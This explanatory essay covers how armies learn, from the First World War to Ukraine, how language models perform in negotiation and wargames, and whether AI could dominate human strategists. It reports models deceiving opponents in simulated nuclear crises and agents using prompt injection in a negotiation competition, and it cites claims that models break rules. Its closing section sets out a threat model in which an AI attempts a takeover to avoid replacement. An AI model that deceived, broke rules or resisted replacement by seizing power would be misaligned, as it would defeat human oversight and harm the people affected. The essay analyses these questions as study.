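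On 1 July 1916 the British attacked on the Somme with about 120,000 men, and nearly half became casualties that day. In one sector, the corps commander had ordered his heavy guns to stop shelling the German front trench ten minutes before the infantry set out, which gave the defenders time to man their machine guns. A major who had fought at Gallipoli wrote to tell him that the guns should keep firing until the infantry had left their trenches, but got no reply. Two weeks later, a different British attack used about twelve times as much artillery per kilometre of front, sent the infantry in right behind the shells, and caught most of the German defenders still in their dugouts.

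The Germans were also losing men needlessly, because their commander insisted on holding every metre of ground and packed the front trenches with infantry. Erich Ludendorff and Paul von Hindenburg took over the army in August 1916. Ludendorff toured the front and demanded honest reports from everyone down to platoon commanders. By 1 December the army had a new manual, under which a few machine-gunners held the front and most troops stayed farther back, where fewer guns could reach them and they could counterattack. Murray estimates that the Germans worked this out in only two months.

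The French had meanwhile learned how to beat the old defence. That autumn at Verdun, Robert Nivelle's troops retook in days ground that the Germans had taken months to capture. Nivelle became commander-in-chief and used the same method on a much wider front in April 1917. His shells fell mostly on the thin forward positions, and his infantry ran into the main defence behind them. He kept attacking, and mutinies spread through the French army.

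In November 1917, at Cambrai, the British opened an attack without the usual ranging shots, which had always warned the enemy. They calculated the guns' aim from maps and the weather, and sent tanks forward with the infantry. They broke through the German defences but had no reserves to exploit the gap. The Germans soon regained the ground with a new method, in which small groups of infantry slipped past strongpoints instead of attacking them head-on. Over the winter they taught this method to more than thirty divisions.

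Even in 1918, lessons spread unevenly. When the Germans attacked in March, most of the British Third Army had adopted defence in depth, but the neighbouring Fifth Army still had its men crowded into the front trenches, and the Germans broke through it. In May the commander of the French Sixth Army made the same mistake. He disregarded orders to defend in depth from Pétain, now commander-in-chief, and overruled three British divisions under him that had just been through the March attack. The Germans broke through again. The French did not stop a major German offensive with a defence in depth until July.

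On 8 August 1918, near Amiens, British, Australian and Canadian troops combined accurate surprise artillery fire, infantry, tanks and aircraft in one plan, which soldiers call combined arms. It had taken more than three and a half years of trench warfare to get there.

Better generals could not have removed all of that delay. Tanks did not exist in 1915, and nobody yet knew how to aim hundreds of guns at targets their crews couldn't see. Defence-in-Depth's *Lions Led by Donkeys* (2014) argues that the British were well behind the Germans at training but more open to radical ideas, which may be why they developed the tank and the Germans didn't. Historians disagree about how much British learning contributed to the victory. Boff examines the main alternative explanation, that German morale collapsed. The German army had lost almost a million men in its own offensives in 1918.

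Ludendorff's army was the quickest to learn tactics, but he seems to have given little thought to what they should achieve. When a subordinate asked about the goal of the March offensive, Ludendorff answered that they would punch a hole and see about the rest. His troops then captured a lot of land that was useless to them and harder to defend than their old lines.

### Different lessons from the same war

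The Treaty of Versailles cut the German officer corps from 20,000 to 4,000. Hans von Seeckt, who led what remained, set up 57 committees to study the First World War while memories were fresh. He asked them what had surprised the army, how well its prewar ideas had worked, what it had learned about using new weapons, and which problems remained unsolved. The army then tested the answers in exercises, including one with motor vehicles in 1922. Even after conquering Poland in 1939, it collected reports on its own failings, the most critical of which came from the higher headquarters, and used the winter to retrain.

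The British army didn't appoint a committee to study the First World War until 1932, and the head of the army later had the committee's criticism toned down.

France drew a more cautious lesson from the same battles. Its army developed the "methodical battle", in which infantry advanced in short, tightly controlled steps under heavy artillery fire. The method grew out of Pétain's careful attacks late in the war, which relied mainly on artillery and kept infantry advances short. It also suited an army of conscripts who, from 1928, served for only a year. But each step took time to plan, and in May 1940 the German tanks moved faster than French headquarters could issue orders.

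One campaign isn't enough evidence that the French lesson was foolish, since the result also depended on where the Germans chose to attack. The German lesson was incomplete too. Murray argues that the Germans studied their tactics rigorously but learned little from the strategic errors that had lost them the First World War. By the end of 1941 they were fighting Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States at once.

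### Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Russia and Ukraine have adapted some of their weapons far faster. CEPA cites an estimate by the drone expert Samuel Bendett that new drones and defences against them appear in a cycle of two weeks to three months. The French research institute Ifri (2026) studied four years of these changes. According to a summary by PubAffairs Bruxelles, flying drones went through eight phases in that time, or about one every six months.

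At first, each side tried to jam the radio links that controlled the other's drones. In 2024, drones appeared that are controlled through a thin glass fibre they unreel as they fly. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, writes in *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies* that jamming can't affect them. *Adaptation War* (2025), his report for the American think tank SCSP, found that these drones were still a small share of the total, so jamming remained important. The summary of Ifri's report therefore seems to overstate the change when it says they made the jamming contest obsolete.

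Long-range attack drones show a similar pattern. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia increased its attacks with ordinary and jet-powered drones during 2026, while Ukraine developed drones that intercept them. Nearly half of the jet-powered drones were getting through at the start of the summer. By December, Ukraine reported stopping 77.4%, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026).

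Larger changes took years, and SCSP's dates give a rough idea of how many. Ukraine created a separate drone force in February 2024, two years after the invasion. It began grouping its brigades into permanent army corps in February 2025, after three years of running them through temporary headquarters. Russia formed its first drone regiment in January 2025 and announced an independent drone force later that year.

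The two armies also spread lessons differently. In Ukraine, front-line units invent a lot, but SCSP found that what they learn doesn't always reach the people who make strategy. Russia started badly, then built a more centralized system for sharing lessons. According to UFPA, researchers studied battles, read commanders' logs and interviewed soldiers, then sent their reports to headquarters, military academies and arms firms. SCSP calls the Russians "fast followers", who copy what works for Ukraine and can then produce or teach it on a larger scale sooner.

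Habit and politics still hinder learning. Kofman (2024), in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, found that Russian forces defended more flexibly in 2023 but kept making aggressive counterattacks that led to heavy losses. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* blames constant infighting between departments and a culture that discourages new ideas. According to Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned*, volunteers, bloggers and private developers help the Russian army learn quickly at the front, but above a certain political level, nobody can correct the strategy.

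### What slows learning, and what a better planner could change

Part of the difference between drones and army corps is that drones provide many more results to learn from. Ukraine's military has reported stopping almost 1,600 attack drones in a single week. Suppose a new method of defence raises the success rate from 55% to 77%. A hundred attempts with each method will almost always show which is better. With only ten attempts each, the old method will do at least as well as the new one about one time in five. An army in the First World War might launch only a few major offensives a year, each in different conditions. A better planner could learn more from each one, perhaps by comparing divisions that had used different methods on the same day, but it would still be limited to the battles that had been fought.

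An enemy who adapts is a problem for any planner. Nivelle's good evidence for his method went out of date within about six months. A cleverer commander might have guessed that the Germans would change their defence, but he couldn't have tested his response to the new defence before facing it. And if both sides have excellent planners, each must also expect the other to anticipate its moves.

A machine could probably help most by spreading lessons through an army faster. Suppose a new drone tactic works for twelve weeks before the enemy finds an answer. An army that needs eight weeks to teach it to every unit gets four weeks of full use, while an army that needs two weeks gets ten. Software could read every report from the front overnight and flag that a major from Gallipoli had spotted a fatal mistake. It would still need honest reports. The intelligence chief of Douglas Haig, the British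 commander, shaped his reports to support Haig's belief that the Germans were about to break, and a machine that relied on them would have been wrong too.

Vested interests are harder to remove, because they belong to the people who would have to act on the advice. Before the Second World War, the head of the US cavalry wanted motor vehicles only to carry his horses to the battlefield, and he obstructed other uses until his superior removed him. A machine has no career to protect, but it can't dismiss a general unless somebody gives it that power. In May 1918, the commander of the French Sixth Army already had the right orders and ignored them.

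In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark, Crone and Patt similarly blame the American armed forces' slow learning on the gap between those who fight and those who supply equipment, the legal separation of military operations from intelligence, and budgets based on predictions instead of current needs. They expect that adding AI to such a system would only speed up thinking and leave the same bottlenecks in place.

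Production also limits how quickly an army can change. In 1914 the British army had, or could expect within six months, enough shells for each gun to fire at its maximum rate for less than seven hours. By 1917 it was firing about three and a half million shells in the eleven days before a single attack. A planner who foresaw the long war would have ordered shells earlier, which might have saved a year, but Britain would still have had to build the factories and train the gunners. Even delivered weapons didn't always reach the battle. The British still had considerable numbers of tanks after Amiens, but most of their later attacks used only a few. Tanks broke down or were lost quickly, supply problems made it hard to gather them in one place as the army advanced, and the high command didn't make full use of the ones it had.

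### Learning faster than the enemy

Despite these delays, one side can still win if its enemy learns even more slowly. In *'Putting Knowledge in Power'*, a study of the British army in the First World War, Fox-Godden (2015) argues that, other things being equal, an army is more likely to win if it adapts faster and better than its opponent. Humans had the same advantage over the animals they hunted to extinction, which could respond only by evolving. If this is right, slow learning would not by itself prevent either humans or an AI from dominating.

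Clark and colleagues go further, arguing that a force that adapts faster can decisively defeat one with better weapons, and that whoever first builds the infrastructure for fast adaptation may gain an insurmountable advantage. Their best example is the Black Sea, where a small Ukrainian force kept changing its sea drones until the Russian fleet could no longer use the open water.

On land, however, leads in adaptation have not lasted. Ryan judged in *Russia's Adaptation Advantage* (2024) that Ukraine had adapted much faster at first, but that Russia had closed the gap after two years. *Ukraine is mastering 21st-century warfare* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) judged that Ukraine was ahead again. These are analysts' opinions, not measurements, but they fit the lack of movement at the front. Bolton and Nagl, in *Innovation and Adaptation* (2026), describe 2024 as a year of minimal territorial gains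 despite losses greater than any in Europe since the Second World War.

The German army is the other awkward case for this view, because it learned tactics faster than its enemies in both world wars and lost both. Its enemies had more men and factories, partly because German decisions had helped to bring the United States into each war. An AI planner that cut the time to spread a lesson from months to days would give its army an advantage in battle. How long the advantage lasted would depend on how soon the enemy got a similar planner, and the army could still lose the war if its government had made too many enemies.

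## How general language models perform in negotiation, open-ended games and wargames

An AI planner is only useful to an army if it can plan well against an enemy who reacts, and it can't practise in an exact simulator of a war because nobody can build one. General language models are the best available test of whether AI can plan well without such a simulator. Developers train them mainly on text and then on many kinds of task, and researchers have tried them in negotiations, long strategy games and simulated crises.

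Cicero, the best-known earlier system, was built specifically for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. In 2022 Meta entered it in 40 online games, and it finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. A language model wrote Cicero's messages, but a separate planning system chose its moves, and that system had learned partly through self-play in an exact simulator of the game. A general model has to both negotiate and plan using what it learned outside the game.

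### Bargaining with people and with other models

Negotiation studies are fairly easy to interpret because each side's gain is a number and people can play the same cases. In *PieArena* (2026), people bargained with language models, and the researchers counted each side's gain as whatever it got beyond its best alternative to a deal. In one case the two sides had $200,000 to divide, and on average the models took about $120,600 and the people about $79,400. In a hiring case with 40 sessions, the people averaged 28,388 points and the models 22,682, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

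In a multiplayer bargaining game cited by *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups of people without AI help also fell well short, achieving only 54% of the possible gains. *Personality engineering with AI agents*, a 2026 review, describes a similar comparison between people and models, in which groups of each gained about as much in total. It reports that the models made modest proposals that the others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Modest proposals work well among partners who respond in kind, but a ruthless opponent might learn to exploit them.

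The choice of model makes a large difference. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 bargained better than Grok 4.20, and both were far ahead of the older GPT-4o-mini. The order stayed the same when the models saw only the other side's offers and not its words. In five of the six types of case, the models did at least as well without the words. In the sixth, the words contained information that the offers didn't, and the models used it.

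A better model doesn't always get more for its own side, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examined bargaining between buyers and suppliers, with 720 negotiations at each of two retail prices. The strongest model tended to reach balanced deals, so a company using it as a buyer would not necessarily pay less. This may be good for business relationships, but it means that a very capable model doesn't necessarily bargain hard.

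How well a model negotiates also depends on its instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents then bargained with one another about 120,000 times, over the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer. Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of each one, while dominant agents claimed more, much as theories of human negotiation predict. Some agents used tactics with no close human equivalent, such as prompt injection, which tricks the other model into treating part of a message as an instruction.

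Those agents all ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition is better evidence about which tactics work than about how well models can bargain. Another 1,550 negotiations paired the agents with 259 people. That part of the study was still under way, and Vaccaro and colleagues used it to compare people's and agents' reported feelings about their negotiations, so it doesn't show whether people or agents bargained better.

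One recent tournament also tested negotiators trained in a simulator. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put rule-based programs, search programs, trained programs and language models into the same market. One program had been trained by reinforcement learning without any rivals. When rivals competed with it for scarce opportunities, it suddenly had far fewer partners to deal with. Another had trained against rivals and avoided this collapse, but it earned less than it should have because a quantity it relied on had a different value in the tournament than in training.

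Both failures support the sceptics' point about training. A negotiator trained in a simulator can do badly outside it if the simulator leaves out something important or gets one number wrong. The language models didn't depend on that simulator, but their skill varied so much between models that general training didn't guarantee success either.

### Simulated nuclear crises

These negotiations were short and had modest stakes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash a much harder task. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power in a crisis with a rival. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

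On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described only in words, without numbers or a ranking. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told about the accident.

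Whether a scenario had a deadline greatly changed the results. The table excludes games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

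Claude's overall lead is weak evidence that it was the best strategist, because a player with even odds in every game would win at least 8 of 12 about 19% of the time. The evidence that deadlines mattered is stronger. Claude won all six games without a deadline, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its eight wins fell at random among its twelve games. But Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

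Claude used deception effectively. When little was at stake, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely push it. When a deadline approached, its reputation for restraint helped it surprise them.

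In one 12-turn game, for example, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, which Claude took as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts had been fairly good, with an average error of 85 points on a scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Claude had a good record of its opponent's past behaviour but failed to see that the approaching deadline would change that behaviour. Human leaders make the same mistake, as Israel did in 1973 when it assumed Egypt's war preparations were another exercise.

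Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary of the study, Payne adds that opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons.

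No people played these games, so the results can't show whether human leaders would have done better. The Cuban missile crisis provides one useful historical comparison. It ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, an option that a leader who never considered any concession would have missed.

### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

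Refusing to concede may have been a sensible way to play Payne's game, because every match ended with a winner and a loser. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame that suggests the rules matter a great deal. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, which had a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war.

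In the third version, Red had an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and this time the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the models' character. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's by letting players describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

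Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They point out that the text used to train language models contains much more about deterrence, coercion and the logic of nuclear war than about how leaders calm a crisis. The two explanations are compatible, since a model might have learned mostly coercive methods and use them only when a game gives it a reason to.

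Evidence from other games also suggests that the rules affect how models play. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played 54 one-on-one matches on a small grid where neither player could see everything the other did. A race to launch a nuclear weapon decided most matches. Ricci attributes this largely to the rules, under which players launched secretly and at the same time, rather than to a failure to understand deterrence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination, though the newest reasoning models complicate both findings.

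A model that is cooperative in one game and ruthless in another may be responding to the incentives, as a good strategist would. But real leaders also have to decide what they want, which players don't do when a designer sets their objective. A government in a border dispute, for example, can choose to live with the dispute for another fifty years, which is often wiser than trying to win it.

### Missing what happens elsewhere on the map

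In a long campaign, a planner also has to keep track of many things at once. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Civilization VI, a computer game in which players build an empire over a game that can last 300 turns or more. Players can win in six ways, including through science, religion, culture and conquest. The models played against the game's built-in opponents through text, using 76 software tools to ask for information and give orders.

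The models won 3 of 23 games, all through science. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 played most of the games, and Kimi-K2.5 played one. Most games were played at Prince, the default difficulty, where an experienced human player would usually win. However, the study included no human players, and a person who couldn't see the map might also do much worse than usual.

Many of the defeats were foreseeable. The models had written advice to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the danger at least 20 turns before the end. In 8 of them, the model did not check at all during those last 20 turns. This doesn't prove that checking would have prevented the defeats.

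Liam Wilkinson, one of the developers, describes an example in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). The model had the best trade network on the map, alliances on every border, and a diplomatic victory within reach. But for about a hundred turns it missed the spread of French culture into every city. By the time it detected this, it had no peaceful way to stop a French cultural victory, so it built two nuclear weapons and destroyed Toulouse. France still won, but by a different type of victory.

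The model saw only what it requested, whereas a human player sees a map, moving units and warning messages without asking. It therefore failed partly because it didn't check what was happening. In another game, France spread Catholicism for 76 turns while the model concentrated on science, even though it had been instructed to use its tool for tracking religion.

The models also had trouble carrying out their own plans. They regularly wrote plans for the next five to ten turns. Depending on the model, they carried out between 48% and 66% of these plans within ten turns, counting a half-completed plan as half. Andrews and colleagues point out that the models may have sensibly dropped some of the others, which the measure can't distinguish from neglect.

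These limits on AI strategy are unlikely to be permanent. Software could remind a model to check its rivals every 20 turns or keep a list of unfinished plans, though Andrews and colleagues have not yet tested such changes. Models released since then may also do better. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a weak score can come from how researchers connect a model to a game. But Civilization has far more going on at once than ARC-AGI-3, and its rivals act whether or not the player is watching.

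### Comparisons with experts

Few wargame studies compare models with people. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a Chinese wargaming platform with records of more than 400,000 battles, and gave strategy questions to several models and about 150 people. On the questions that asked for a plan, the best players and military instructors scored 92.3 out of 100, experienced players 80.7 and GPT-4.1 60.0. Beginners, who knew some game theory but had little practice, scored 45.0. A language model marked the answers, so the scores also depend on how well it marks.

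Yin and colleagues also had a model fight battles against demonstration programs in 16 scenarios. Their agent used a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with hand-written rules to turn the model's decisions into plans. Its win rate ranged from 5% to 65%, depending on the scenario. On average, it won about 63% of its battles against the Blue program but only 19% against the Red one. In one scenario it won every battle against Blue and none against Red. Either the scenarios favoured Red or the Red program was better, so the win rates are weak evidence of the model's general skill.

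No people fought those battles for comparison. On questions about planning, the models did better than beginners and much worse than experts. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models asked to simulate teams of such experts. The choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their teams' choices.

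In November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives in a wargame at George Mason University's National Security Institute (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and it lasted five turns, covering about 24 hours.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the boarding party with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic oil. It also released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. Some of the attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. Splitting an alliance is good strategy, and the model did it without any training for this crisis. It also responded so quickly that the attachés felt under constant pressure.

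The model was less good at pursuing a goal. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment with no clear connection to Russia's aims. Outside experts on Russia also found it too logical and measured. For example, it made no direct nuclear threats and never overreacted. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not how Vladimir Putin makes decisions.

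The game had no winner, and no human team played Russia for comparison. The attachés and experts judged whether the model behaved like Russia, which is different from judging whether its plan would have worked.

### Human oddity

Some critics doubt that better instructions could make a model behave like a human leader. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that people bring personal grudges and favourites into a wargame and forget things in ways that are hard to predict, and that no policy expert can draw on as much information as a language model does. Cohen thinks this extra knowledge makes a model less useful in a professional wargame, because the game's purpose is to study how people make decisions.

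She also doubts that a model understands victory as people do. Human players in a grand strategic game think about whether governments and civilians will survive, and balance their own interests against the need for general stability. A model pursues whatever goal it is given, and may break the rules to achieve it. Cohen gives the example of OpenAI models that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and asks why anyone would trust such a system to keep a wargame's secrets.

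Her argument is strong where a model has to stand in for a human leader, but it is a much weaker reason to think that a model would be a poor strategist, because forgetfulness and grudges usually make plans worse. The model's opponents would still be human, though. A model that predicts everyone will be as logical as it is could fail to anticipate a leader who escalates because he feels humiliated, or who keeps fighting after the war has stopped making sense.

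None of these studies tests that weakness properly. Payne's models faced other models, and the attachés in the Arctic game were diplomatic professionals in a room together, with no real territory or careers at risk. The models in one study failed to distinguish pacifists from sociopaths, which is a bad sign, but those models are now more than two years old.

### What a wargame can prove

A wargame is a simulation, so a good result in one doesn't show that a model could win a real conflict. When players can describe any action, someone has to decide what happens next. The Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway in May 1942, and an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. A senior admiral overruled him and put one of them back in the game. A month later, American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle. Anyone who had learned strategy from that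 rehearsal would have been too confident that carriers were safe.

An AI umpire has the same power, and as Matlin argued about open-ended wargames, it may reward whatever sounds plausible. If the players and the umpire have learned from the same books, they may share the same mistakes. Wargame designers have long worked with human umpires, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using some of their practices to improve tests judged by an AI system. Games like Civilization avoid the problem because the software applies fixed rules, but they leave out much of what makes real politics difficult. Forecasting contests also avoid the problem, because real events decide who was right.

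The tests also can't show that text alone is enough to learn strategy, because current models have had a lot of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming. Some of the planning skill in these studies may come from practice in those exact environments, even though they weren't built for bargaining or war.

That would fit Ngo's account of how an AI could learn a chief executive's job. Sceptics could reply that the skill still depends on exact environments, just different ones. Researchers could learn more by giving a model the same wargame before and after its reinforcement learning, but none of these studies did so. The results still count against the strongest form of the simulator objection, because general models can bargain, deceive and divide an alliance without a simulator of those tasks.

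### Trials with real goods

A market with real goods can test negotiation without an umpire. Anthropic's *Project Deal* set up a week-long marketplace in its San Francisco office, where Claude models bought and sold on behalf of employees. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

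Some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals on average, earned $2.68 more per item as a seller, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each price difference was more than a tenth of the average deal, which was worth about $22. The employees with the weaker model didn't clearly notice their disadvantage, which could become important if people start using AI agents for larger purchases.

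This is some of the best evidence that a more capable model can gain more from other agents in practice. It seems to conflict with the supply-chain study, in which the strongest model favoured balanced deals, but the two studies used different models and instructions. An office market is also an easy test, because colleagues have little reason to cheat one another and a bad deal costs only a few dollars.

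Running a business is harder because mistakes build up and customers look for weaknesses. In 2025 Anthropic let an earlier Claude model run a small shop in its office, in a trial called Project Vend. The shop lost money, partly because the model let customers talk it into discounts and sold metal cubes below cost. A human shopkeeper would soon see the losses and raise prices. The model could also see the losses, but it kept going back to the same mistakes.

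## Whether weak human strategy makes dominance easier or harder for AI

Most of those tests measured whether a model could bargain, plan or trade about as well as a person. Dominance is a much higher bar than matching even the best human strategists, because a system would have to beat them by enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

If humans are weak strategists, an AI can match them more easily. Whether it can also dominate them more easily depends on why they are weak. People are bad both at multiplying twenty-digit numbers in their heads and at picking winning lottery numbers. A calculator is far better at the multiplication, but no machine can pick better lottery numbers. If strategy is like multiplication, an AI has a lot of room to outperform humans. If it is like the lottery, the AI's plans will fail about as often as ours do, and for the same reasons.

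### The case for a low ceiling

Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help less with long-term decisions, and they think strategy is closer to the lottery. They mainly compare it to the weather. Over days to weeks, forecasts that take a huge amount of computation beat simple ones. Further ahead, the best forecast is close to the seasonal average, which anyone can look up.

If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather twice as accurately lets a forecaster see two days further ahead. Measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds only about twenty days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

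Barak and Edelman expect politics and business to behave similarly, since the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. Both firms have excellent engineers, so the all-AI firm can gain an advantage only from its long-term decisions, where Barak and Edelman think extra skill helps least.

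One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so a general argument about diminishing returns can't rule out dominance. A planner also doesn't have to foresee everything. Nobody can predict exactly where a car will be in three hours, but the driver can still reach the right town by steering. Many long-term goals can be reached this way, and unpredictability is mainly a problem for plans that can't be corrected once they have begun. Barak and Edelman could reply that a human chief executive can steer too, using the same short-term tools.

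In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They say machines won at chess because people are slow, and that speed is irrelevant in most other areas. In many of those areas, they think high irreducible error limits how well anyone can perform, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

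The Brier score, which forecasting tournaments use, makes this claim more exact. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it a chance q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. The second forecaster will often look bad, but no machine could improve that expected score by more than 0.01.

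This assumes that 70% is the best forecast anyone could make, which depends on what they know. Suppose the chance is really 95% in two-thirds of cases and 20% in the rest, and a spy in the enemy's cabinet can tell which. The average is still 70%, but someone who listens to the spy expects a score of about 0.085. Part of the error that looked irreducible came from missing information. An AI that read millions of documents might sometimes work out what the spy knows, although it couldn't learn of a decision the enemy had not yet made.

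### Whether humans are near the limit

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander and his co-authors agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that some forecasting error is irreducible, but see no reason to place the limit at the human level. They doubt that there is a single human level, since the best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world. The apparent limit has also moved over time, from professional pundits in 1980 to individual superforecasters and then to teams of them. They compare Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning to seeing that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light.

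Alexander and his co-authors add that evolution never selected humans for the best possible Brier score, so it would be a strange coincidence if we had reached it. This is a good reason to expect some room for improvement beyond human level, but it doesn't show how much, and they concede that forecasting may not have much further to go. The history of improvement doesn't show how much room is left either, since sprinters have also kept breaking records, but by smaller and smaller margins.

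*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) gives predicting the shapes of proteins as an example of a task where AI had plenty of room to outperform people. Efforts had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The essay also cites theorem proving, where AI systems now solve problems that people had worked on for years. Speed alone doesn't explain either result, and in both cases people had reached a human limit that was short of what was possible.

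These examples show that a field can look stuck for reasons unrelated to chance, but they are less helpful for deciding whether politics is such a field. A protein's shape follows from physics and is much the same each time, and a proof is either valid or not. But each election happens only once, and nobody can check a forecast of it until it is over.

The same essay also gives reasons to doubt that people with AI tools would keep up with AI working alone. In chess, teams of a human and a computer beat computers playing alone for years, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything, although Garry Kasparov was still defending such teams in 2017. If the same happened in strategy, the human chief executive in Barak and Edelman's example would become a handicap. The firm could still compete on equal terms by letting its own AI make the decisions, so the humans might lose control of their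 firm without any one AI becoming dominant.

### A model of skill and luck

A simple model shows how skill and unpredictability combine. Suppose each side's result in a contest is its skill plus random luck, and the higher result wins. Each side's luck is drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If one side's skill is higher by d, its chance of winning is Φ(d / (σ√2)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The √2 is there because both sides' luck varies.

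With a skill gap of 1, the better side wins 76% of contests when σ is 1 but 56% when σ is 5. To win 99% of contests, it needs a gap of about 3.3 when σ is 1 and about 16 when σ is 5.

The formula depends only on the ratio of the difference in skill to the amount of luck, σ, so the win rates of human generals alone can't show how much a far better strategist would gain. Suppose the better of two generals wins 56% of the time. That would happen if they differed in skill by 1 and σ were 5, but also if they differed by 0.2 and σ were 1. An AI better than both generals by 5 would win about 76% of its contests in the first case and more than 99.9% in the second.

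A small advantage matters much more when the results of many contests add up. Over 100 independent contests, the total advantage from skill grows a hundredfold, while the combined effect of luck grows only tenfold, because good and bad luck partly cancel. A side that wins 56% of single contests then comes out ahead overall 92% of the time.

Luck averages out less over the battles of a war than over independent contests, because one mistake can affect many battles. If a commander is wrong about whether the enemy will keep fighting, the mistake affects all of them. Suppose a tenth of the variance in luck is common to all 100 contests. The better side's chance of coming out ahead then falls from 92% to about 67%, and even a million contests would barely raise it. An early defeat can also destroy the army that was supposed to fight the later battles, so a side that would have come out ahead on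 average may never fight them.

A single attempt to seize power leaves even less room for failure. An attempt with a 56% chance of success has a 44% chance of failing, after which the survivors will probably shut the AI down or restrict its access. An AI would have little reason to take that risk if waiting were safe, but it might if it expected its owners to replace it next month. A low ceiling on strategy therefore makes a successful takeover less likely without ruling out a destructive attempt.

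In the model, resources can also matter more than skill. If σ is 5 and the worse strategist has extra troops and money worth 10 points, it beats an opponent with one more point of skill about 90% of the time. This fits Patel's view that power depends on far more than intelligence.

### Forecasting against professionals

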